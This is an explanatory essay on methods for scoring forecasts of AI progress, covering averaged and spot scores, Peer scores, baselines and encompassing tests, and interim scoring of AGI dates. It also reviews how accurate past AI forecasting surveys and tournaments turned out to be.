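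Both scores are useful, because Anna's forecast was the better guide in February and Ben's was better by September. But by September anyone who had read the same news could have said 95%, so the closing score mostly shows who kept up with it. People who consult AI timeline forecasts are usually in the position of a February reader, with years to go and little news to help them. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as an accurate one made before other good forecasts. Predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is a greater achievement a year before the official figures come out than five days before.

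### Averaging over a question's life

The simplest remedy is the average that put Anna ahead. Each forecast stands until its author replaces it, and every day counts equally.

Metaculus averages all its main scores this way. Its Baseline score is a rescaled log score. For a yes-or-no question, if $q$ is the probability a forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right,

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 q)$$

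A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, forecasts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth, and raises it to 80% on the fifth. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

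When a question can settle early, averaging a proper score only over the time before the answer is known can reward exaggeration. Suppose a question runs for two years, and a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the event happens at the end of the first year, a 20% chance that it happens at the end of the second, and a 50% chance that it doesn't happen. Her honest forecast at the start is 50%. Her first-year forecast makes up her whole score if the event happens at the end of the first year, but only half of it otherwise. In her expected score, a yes therefore has a weight of 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4, and a no has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She gets the best expected score by reporting 0.4/0.65, or about 62%.

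Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores over the whole period up to the scheduled closing date, counting the time after the answer is known as zero. Forecasters who were right about an event that happened early therefore get surprisingly small scores.

Questions that resolve early also distort track records. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving yes this week and otherwise resolving no after five years. An optimist forecasts 99% on all ten. A week later, five have resolved yes, and the optimist's Brier score is 0.0001. After five years, the other five have resolved no, and the score is 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question.

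Many AI questions, such as "Will an AI system do X by the end of 2030?", can settle as a yes on any day but usually can't settle as a no until the deadline has passed. If someone in 2026 compiles a scoreboard from such questions that have already settled, it will contain almost only yes answers and make whoever expected the fastest progress look more accurate than they are. The fair procedure is to group questions by deadline and score them only after it has passed, which is roughly how Metaculus assigns questions to its leaderboards.

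### Fixed lead times

Averaging still rewards constant attention. Metaculus acknowledges that a forecaster who forgets to update may score badly for lack of time rather than judgement, but it keeps the average because it wants its published forecasts to be up to date.

Someone who wants to measure foresight can choose the scoring days in advance and ignore the other days. Nine months before the deadline, at the end of March, Anna's forecast gets 0.16 and Ben's gets 0.64. Three months before the deadline, Anna's still gets 0.16 and Ben's gets 0.0025. The scorer should keep these results separate, because averaging them would hide that Ben was poor at long range and excellent at short range. The scorer should count back from the deadline or forward from the question's opening, rather than back from the event, because a question that resolves as "no" has no event to count from.

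Metaculus publishes a version of this called a spot score, which uses only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when the site reveals the community prediction. Metaculus hides that prediction at first on many tournament questions because it is more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it, so anyone could get a decent score by copying it. Metaculus has also suggested a leaderboard that would score everyone when 10% of a question's life had passed, or about five weeks into a one-year question.

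Spot scores are especially useful for comparing people with software, which can revise a forecast every hour, day and night. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus compares its bots and professional forecasters by their spot scores on questions both answered.

However, scoring forecasts only at fixed lead times produces data slowly. A question open for a year supplies just one score at each chosen lead time, and a track record at a ten-year lead time takes at least ten years to build.

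### People who join late

Suppose Clara joins Anna and Ben's question on 1 October and forecasts 95%. Her average score over the days she took part is 0.0025, by far the best of the three, though she did nothing that Ben hadn't done four months earlier.

The remedy is to compare two forecasters only on days when both had an active forecast. In October Clara then ties with Ben and beats Anna, which fairly reflects her contribution. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open does something similar. Its leaderboards use a relative Brier score, which compares a person's daily scores with the crowd's on the days when that person had an active forecast, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

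Metaculus's equivalent is the Peer score. At each moment it is the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{Peer}_i = \frac{100}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (\ln q_i - \ln q_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasters and $q_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to the right answer. The scores on any question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score. With only Anna and Ben taking part, Anna's Peer score is +110 in each of the first five months and −46 in each of the next five. November and December count as zeros because the question has already settled, so her average for the year is +27 and Ben's is −27.

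On Metaculus, a forecaster scores zero for any time before their first forecast, and the site records their coverage, which is the share of the question's life after they joined. A forecaster who would earn +20 at every moment but joins halfway through gets a score of +10 and coverage of 50%. Tournaments add up Peer scores, so she gets half the points she would have earned by forecasting from the start. The general Peer accuracy leaderboard divides total score by total coverage, which alone would bring her back to +20. To stop people winning by luck, it treats any total coverage below 30 questions as 30, so a lucky +200 on a single question becomes +6.7.

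The tournament rule seems better for judging AI timelines because it gives forecasters no credit for months when they had no active forecast. Dividing by coverage also lets a forecaster wait for big news, find a question where others have not yet reacted, and earn a large Peer score just for seeing the news first.

### A baseline with the same public data

Anna, Ben and Clara could all forecast worse than a simple rule. To find out, the scorer has to update the rule as well as their forecasts.

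Suppose a rule of thumb, applied to public exam results, gives 30% for the first five months and 95% once the near miss is public. Its average Brier score over the ten months is 0.246. Against this rule, Ben's skill is −30% and Anna's is +35%. But if a careless scorer freezes the rule at its January value of 30%, the rule's score worsens to 0.49 and Ben appears to have a skill of +34%, all of which comes from the news in June.

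Each forecast needs a baseline computed from what was public on the day the forecast was made. For METR's time horizon, that means refitting the trend after each new measurement, using only the measurements published by then.

In *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, Clements and Harvey (2006) compared professional forecasters' probabilities of a fall in US output with those of a statistical model. They re-estimated the model for each survey date on the data that respondents could have seen, before later corrections. They judged the outcomes by the first published figures, since nobody could have predicted how statisticians would revise them.

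Even a fair comparison of scores can miss information in a forecast. Suppose the chance of an event depends on two unrelated clues, each favourable half the time. The chance is 90% if both are favourable, 50% if one is, and 10% if neither is. The baseline uses only one clue and the community uses only the other, so each forecast is 70% when its own clue is favourable and 30% when it isn't. Both get an average Brier score of 0.21, so the community's skill over the baseline is zero. But a reader who adds the two forecasts and subtracts 50% gets the true chance every time and scores 0.17.

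A regression can detect this. Let $b_t$ be the baseline's probability for question $t$, $c_t$ the community's, and $y_t$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Then estimate

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 b_t + \beta_2 c_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the remaining error. If $\beta_2$ is clearly above zero, the community's forecasts contain something the baseline lacks. If it is indistinguishable from zero, there is no evidence that a reader with the baseline gains anything from the community. With the two clues, both coefficients are 1 and $\alpha$ is −0.5. For a community that had repeated the baseline with some random noise added, $\beta_2$ would be zero.

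Ordinary regression picks the weights that give the combined forecast the best Brier score. Clements and Harvey also give a version that maximizes the log score. They recommend leaving both weights unconstrained. Other common versions of the test force the weights to add up to one or fix the baseline's weight at one. These can wrongly detect added information when the forecasters made poor use of what they knew, which is a real possibility with survey answers.

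The results depended on lead time. For the next quarter, the survey average of professional forecasters and the model, which used only public data on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, each added information to the other. Four quarters ahead, the model still added information to the survey, but the survey added nothing detectable to the model. AI forecasts may differ from recession forecasts, but this is a good reason to run the test separately at each lead time before assuming that experts' knowledge of the near term extends to the long run.

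The test needs many settled questions. In Clements and Harvey's simulations, the log-score version too often found added information when there were only a few dozen forecasts. Clements and Harvey later found, in *Combining probability forecasts* (2011), that the result can also depend on how the two forecasts are combined. A hundred daily forecasts on one question share a single outcome, so treating them as a hundred observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. Using one forecast per question, made at a fixed lead time, is safer. The arrival of AGI will have only one outcome, so the regression can be run only on other questions.

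### Scoring a date before the event arrives

An AGI forecast is not entirely unscorable while AGI is absent. Every year that passes without it is an outcome to which the forecaster gave some probability. If $F(t)$ is the probability a forecaster gave to arrival by time $t$, the probability they gave to what has happened so far is $1 - F(t)$, and their log score so far is

$$\ln(1 - F(t))$$

This score builds up year by year. Write $h_s$ for the chance the forecaster gives to arrival in year $s$, assuming it has not come earlier. Then

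$$\ln(1 - F(t)) = \sum_{s \le t} \ln(1 - h_s)$$

A forecaster who gives each year a 10% chance loses about 0.11 for each year that ends without the event. When the event happens, the last term becomes the log of $h_s$ for that year, and the total is the log of the probability the forecaster had given to that year.

Forecasters lose less before arrival than many people expect. Suppose one forecaster gave a 50% chance of arrival by a date that has now passed without it, and a sceptic gave 5%. Their log scores are −0.69 and −0.05. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the sceptic, is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the sceptic about 66% of their trust. If the event had happened, the ratio would have been 10 to 1 in favour of the other forecaster, which is much stronger evidence than one missed date provides.

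The same arithmetic applies to Daniel Kokotajlo's probability of about 20% for AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, the result will favor someone who said 2% over him by only 1.2 to 1.

A longer example shows how the forecaster with the best score can change over time. The early forecaster below puts 50% on arrival by the end of 2027, 20% on 2028 to 2030, 15% on 2031 to 2040, and the rest on later or never. The late forecaster puts 5%, 10% and 35% on the same three periods. The denier says it will never happen.

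| What happens | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Denier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2027 (score so far) | −0.69 | −0.05 | 0 |
| No arrival by the end of 2030 (score so far) | −1.20 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Arrival in 2028–2030 (final score) | −1.61 | −2.30 | −∞ |
| Arrival in 2031–2040 (final score) | −1.90 | −1.05 | −∞ |

If AGI arrives in 2029, it will have come after the date by which the early forecaster gave it a 50% chance, but that forecaster will still beat the late one by 2 to 1. Until AGI arrives, the denier leads, because an interim score always favours whoever gave the least probability to arrival so far. Optimists have the opposite advantage on questions that can settle early only as a yes. An interim score can count against a forecaster who keeps expecting AGI too soon, but it can't show that a sceptic's dates are right.

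A forecast still counts after it is revised. A forecaster who said "50% by 2025" in 2020 and moved to 2035 in 2024 has two dated forecasts, each with its own running score, and the 2020 forecast is the one to use for judging foresight five years ahead. Repeated postponement eventually does a lot of damage to a forecaster's score. Suppose someone says "50% within three years" and says it again each time three years pass without AGI, while a sceptic says 5% each time. After four rounds, or twelve years, the ratio is $1.9^4$, about 13 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

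Once the date of AGI is known, the log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to that date. It gives no credit for a near miss, so a forecaster who was certain of 2031 does as badly if AGI arrives in 2032 as if it arrives in 2060. Metaculus considered scores that reward closeness, but its users were split, and it kept the log score. It adds a small, uniform amount of probability across the dates in every forecast so that no score falls to minus infinity.

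### Are small, frequent revisions a sign of skill?

If the final score is decades away, it would help to recognize good forecasters by their habits. The best evidence on this comes from Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues. *Small steps to accuracy* (2020) studied 515 people from the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, which ran between 2011 and 2015. It covered people who worked alone, without seeing one another's forecasts, and who had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were mostly about geopolitics, and half were open for 81 days or less.

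Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they deliberately re-entered the same number. For example, someone who enters 25%, then 25% again, then 45%, then 9% has made three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average revision of 28 percentage points. To keep luck on particular questions from creating a pattern, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

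More accurate forecasters tended to revise often and in small steps. Accuracy was measured by a daily Brier score averaged over the question, on the older scale from 0 (best) to 2, where always saying 50% gets 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits, who made 1.7 forecasts per question and typically moved by 20 points, had a predicted score of 0.36. The predicted score was 0.33 for one who typically moved by 10 points and 0.39 for one who moved by 31. It was also 0.33 for one who made 2.8 forecasts per question. Re-entering an earlier forecast unchanged was associated with slightly worse accuracy. Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions did better than those who made large, infrequent ones mostly because of better discrimination, and much less because of better calibration.

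These habits are weaker evidence than a track record. Accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other half, while the size of revisions correlated at 0.45 with accuracy. Once Atanasov and colleagues accounted for past accuracy, the effect of revision size shrank by about three-quarters and the effect of frequency by about half. They suggest that habits will be most useful where there is no track record yet, and they give questions about disruptive technologies as an example of those that settle only in the distant future.

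Whether that works depends on why the two habits went with accuracy, and the reasons differ. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than anyone else but were more accurate by their last forecasts. They also clicked on more news links. This is Ben's kind of skill, and a daily average rewards it. People who made small revisions were better mainly in their first forecasts, and they moved less because they had less to correct.

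Making smaller revisions does not by itself make someone a better forecaster. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final scores got up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%.

This explanation gives us less reason to trust small revisions on a question about the 2040s. On a question that closes in 81 days, a forecaster who starts out badly wrong soon meets evidence that forces a large revision, so small revisions are a sign of a good first forecast. If the question has decades to run, the same forecaster can move by a point or two a year for a long time before anything forces a correction. Small revisions might then come from a good first forecast or from stubborn attachment to a bad one, and the tournament has no data that could distinguish the two. Forecasters can also easily fake the habit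 once they know that others are looking for it.

The study's revisions are changes in the probability of a fixed event by a fixed deadline, but AI forecasters mostly publish changes in a median date. The two are hard to compare, because a three-year shift in the median can mean a large or a small change in the probability of AGI by 2030, depending on the rest of the distribution.

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to fields where large shifts are much more common, such as clinical drug trials, where evidence arrives in a few highly informative pieces. AI forecasting may be one of these fields. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was as informative as the AI Futures Project thought, a large revision was the right response, and a forecaster who moved by two points would have underreacted.

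## How accurate have forecasters been on AI questions that are now settled?

The first AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2016, produced the earliest large set of AI forecasts that people can now check. In it, 352 machine-learning researchers answered questions about HLMI and about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each task, they gave the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

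Levermore (2023) checked the list six and a half years later. He allowed one year for a laboratory to do the work, so he scored the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years. He counted only public achievements and judged that AI systems had managed ten of the 32 tasks. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine, and their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

Levermore then tested whether earlier or later forecasts would have scored better. Multiplying the researchers' forecast times by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. Even a shift by a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse, so the researchers had the overall speed of progress about right.

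The researchers were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, or up to 10% if it was lower than that, which sorted the tasks into three groups.

| Probability for the first 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The groups are in the right order, but their discrimination comes to only 0.021, and about 70% of that comes from the one task at 90%, which was playing poker well enough to win the World Series. Someone who had given all 32 tasks the same probability, anywhere from 25% to 40%, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore also reassigned the researchers' dates to the tasks at random and got 0.31, which makes the real forecasts look well ordered. However, he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible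 shuffles is about 0.27. (His rounding does cost the researchers something, as he points out, because a task close to its 50% date still counts as 10%.)

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates for the same list with what had happened. Six tasks came earlier than the researchers expected, and six came later or were overdue. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90% range.

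AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts look very inaccurate. The median researcher expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had already beaten champions in 2019. Alexander reports that AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none later.

Part of that lopsided count was inevitable, because no task could yet have been late. Alexander was writing in 2023, and every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later. It is more telling that AI did eight of the nine tasks before the date by which respondents had given it a 10% chance of doing so. If those 10% dates had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have been done that early. AI had already done some of the eight before the survey, and respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask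 about a finished task. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and did five tasks that no AI had done before, which the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that in both years researchers predicted moderately hard tasks would take five to ten years because that sounds like a reasonable answer. If so, the 2016 forecasts did well in large part because of when AI happened to accomplish the tasks.

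### Metaculus and the first benchmark contests

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Lead times ranged from six months to more than six years. Most questions asked for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark, the speed of the top supercomputers, or the count of new papers in a subfield.

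Open Philanthropy (2023) examined where each true value fell within the community's final distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly from the bottom of the distributions to the top. They were spread evenly across all the questions together, but this was because opposite errors cancelled out. The community expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain the difference.

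Metaculus's AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range the question allows. The average for all of Metaculus's numerical questions was 2.17. About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the even spread, so the community knew something, but the comparison with the rest of the site is hard to interpret because scores also depend on the range each question allows. When the range is very wide, anyone can score well by ruling out most of it. Open Philanthropy suggests that the AI questions may also have been harder or attracted less careful work.

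Laplace's rule of succession is a better baseline for yes-or-no questions. Under this rule, if something has happened $s$ times in $n$ opportunities, the chance of it happening next time is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared the Metaculus community's forecasts with the rule on 1,373 settled questions. The community beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI, so its AI forecasts improved on a simple count of past events, but by less than its forecasts on other subjects did.

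The benchmark errors were larger in a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in mid-2021 from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Hypermind's experienced forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results. They expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU, and it scored 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

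The 13% forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too low, but it would have been too high if the question had closed a couple of months earlier. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50% around the deadline. We can learn little about a forecaster from one benchmark question when a single paper can move the answer by 43 points.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd had. In July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The Metaculus community did about as well. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range forecast by Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month.

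Steinhardt uses these results to rank Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts, then the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Hypermind last. Sarma and colleagues repeat part of this ranking as evidence about which types of forecaster to trust, but the evidence is weak because it rests on two benchmarks. The tournament also had not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants' forecasts for 2024 against the Metaculus forecasts for 2024 as they stood in August 2023.

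He also noticed that experts looked better when they wrote their forecasts down. The previous year he had judged researchers mainly by hallway conversations, and they had seemed to underestimate progress even more than the professional forecasters did. He suggests that the people who register forecasts may be the more knowledgeable ones, or that they may think harder when money is at stake. Some experts also have information that isn't public. One participant in both contests commented on the post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score months before its release.

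### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts, then worked in teams to revise them and write down their reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much despite four months of discussion, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately.

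Published summaries are inconsistent about the size of the groups. Hadshar, in a summary co-written with the institute, divides the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters. The two totals are probably reversed, since 89 superforecasters would fit the tables. The tables also show that only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI risk, so the experts' figures on AI may come from a fairly small group.

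By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned what AI systems could do, and Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome. (QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.)

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
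| Gold medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probability forecasters gave to a benchmark score presumably covers any result at least that high. If so, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, because results would land in the upper half of the distribution as often as in the lower half. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to that. By the same standard, their 24.6% average shows a moderate bias toward slow progress, and the superforecasters' 9.7% average shows a strong one.

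The olympiad question should probably not count in that average. Participants forecast the year AI would win a gold medal, and a question like that can settle early only if the event happens. Without it, the averages rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, but the bias and the gap between the groups remain.

The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost \$7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected \$4.50 and the median expert \$3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were further off on both questions because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They had also expected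 faster progress on AI, where it made them more accurate, so neither the AI results nor the climate results alone can show which group understands technology better.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

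However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat. These results don't justify using the no-change rule for AI, since it would have been confidently wrong about the olympiad. The tournament's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show much about how its participants did on AI, which supplied only a small part of the questions.

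### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Most of the questions above compared experts with generalists, but the AI Digest survey drew on people who already expected AI to advance fast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers found them mainly through X and a newsletter. Epoch AI's analysis found that 73% reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

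All the questions had the same end-of-2025 deadline, so fast progress could not distort the sample by settling some of them early. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which set records on several of the benchmarks. The table gives starting values from before and after the announcement where the two differ substantially.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
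| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
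| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were good on benchmarks. On all five, the median forecast was closer to the result than the no-change rule would have been, even with the higher starting figure for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated the Cybench result partly because they ignored its past trend, and partly because many expected companies to keep quiet about models that are good at hacking.

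The near-perfect forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The median among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The later group also started from an inflated number. OpenAI measured o3's score at 24%, but Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%.

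Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but this explains only a small part of the error. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning a combined \$6.4 billion or so a year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year, which would have raised that figure to at most \$19.2 billion. It actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents overestimated the growth in public concern, and the no-change rule would have been much more accurate on that question.

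Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmark questions, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Over a hundred people gave ranges for each question, but they were all forecasting the same result, so this is only a rough check of calibration on seven outcomes.

The organisers also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models.

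| Would the risk level rise? | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The average score over the three scored questions is 0.26, marginally worse than saying 50% every time. Most of the error came from the weapons question. Many forecasters doubted that a model could invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but a model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. The persuasion question became void because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which is a risk with any question that a company's own policy settles.

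### Early results from the expert panel

Some of the LEAP panel's questions for 2026 have not reached their deadlines, but a result can already show that a forecast was too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. That matched the experts' median for 2030 about five years early, and because the question asks for the best score, the answer for 2026 cannot be lower than 33%.

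The miss is embarrassing, but it amounts to about three problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve. With so few problems, luck on one or two of them moves the score by 7 or 13 points.

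The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. METR's May 2026 measurement of 3.1 hours had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was within about 20 minutes of the experts' median. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports median forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours, which were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Growth from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the slower of the two trends people usually quote, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' eight-hour forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown, which makes it a better test of their judgement than their forecast for 2026, though METR would still need tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon.

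### When forecasters grade themselves

In the records so far, someone other than the forecasters usually judged the outcomes. But the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that real progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

A percentage like this compares amounts of time. Suppose a scenario has a benchmark score rise from 20% to 50% over twelve months, passing 40% after eight. If the real score is 40% after twelve months, eight months of predicted progress has taken twelve, which is two-thirds of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 32 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take 48 months, ending in spring 2029. That is near the early end of the group's revised range for AGI, 2029 to 2032. This estimate assumes that the rest of the scenario would unfold at the same slower pace, but a forecaster could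 be too optimistic about this year's benchmarks and still be right about a later acceleration.

The number is easy to understand, but unlike a Brier or log score, it does not account for how confident anyone was. If Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2028 meant the middle of that year, he should have expected an even chance that progress would run below about 85% of the scenario's pace. Two-thirds is still slow compared with 85%, but much less so than compared with 100%.

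Forecasters who grade themselves have to choose which statements in a long story count as predictions, how much weight each gets, and how to score those that came partly true. In this case the group gave itself an unflattering score, which makes deliberate leniency less likely, but another grader could choose different statements and get a different percentage.

A list of separate predictions has the same problem if the wording is loose. Each year the State of AI Report grades its predictions from the year before. One of them was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". The 2026 edition counts this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July, though it adds that this did not amount to overall supremacy. There are many leaderboards, so a prediction that any one of them could fulfil was likely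 to come true from the start.

Members of the AI Futures Project have also made forecasts under stricter conditions, in the AI Digest survey. Of those who agreed to share their results, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Eli Lifland kept his own entry anonymous because he decided how questions were settled and chose the scoring method. His role means the scoring wasn't fully independent either, but most of the questions were about a published number, which leaves much less room for interpretation than a scenario does.

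### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

People who follow these results often say forecasters keep underestimating AI. The table compares the records. "Too slow" means forecasters expected less progress than occurred.

| Forecasts made | Forecasters | What AI systems can do | Other AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers | Right on average; too slow on language and coding, too fast on games and robots | – |
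| Before mid-2023 | Metaculus tournament | Too slow | Too fast on computing power and publications |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Far too slow | – |
| Mid-2022 | Researchers | Too slow | – |
| Mid-2022 | Metaculus and Steinhardt | About right | – |
| Mid to late 2022 | Persuasion tournament | Too slow, superforecasters more so | – |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Mostly close; too slow on Cybench and OSWorld | Revenue far too low, public concern too high |
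| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Too fast | – |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | Too slow on one programming test | – |

Forecasters often underestimated AI progress, but the rows in the table are not fully independent evidence of this. The records of Hypermind, Steinhardt and the tournament all include MATH and MMLU, and their errors largely reflect the same sudden improvement in language models that the 2022 researchers missed. Before that improvement, the bias was not obvious. Open Philanthropy mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

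The error also depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. People who followed benchmarks closely did well from mid-2022 onward, while the *AI 2027* group expected more progress than occurred. The 2016 researchers were too optimistic about tasks involving robots or video games. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory erred in both directions even within one survey, whose respondents guessed about half the true revenue and three times the true level of public concern. Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made some of these more accurate and others less so.

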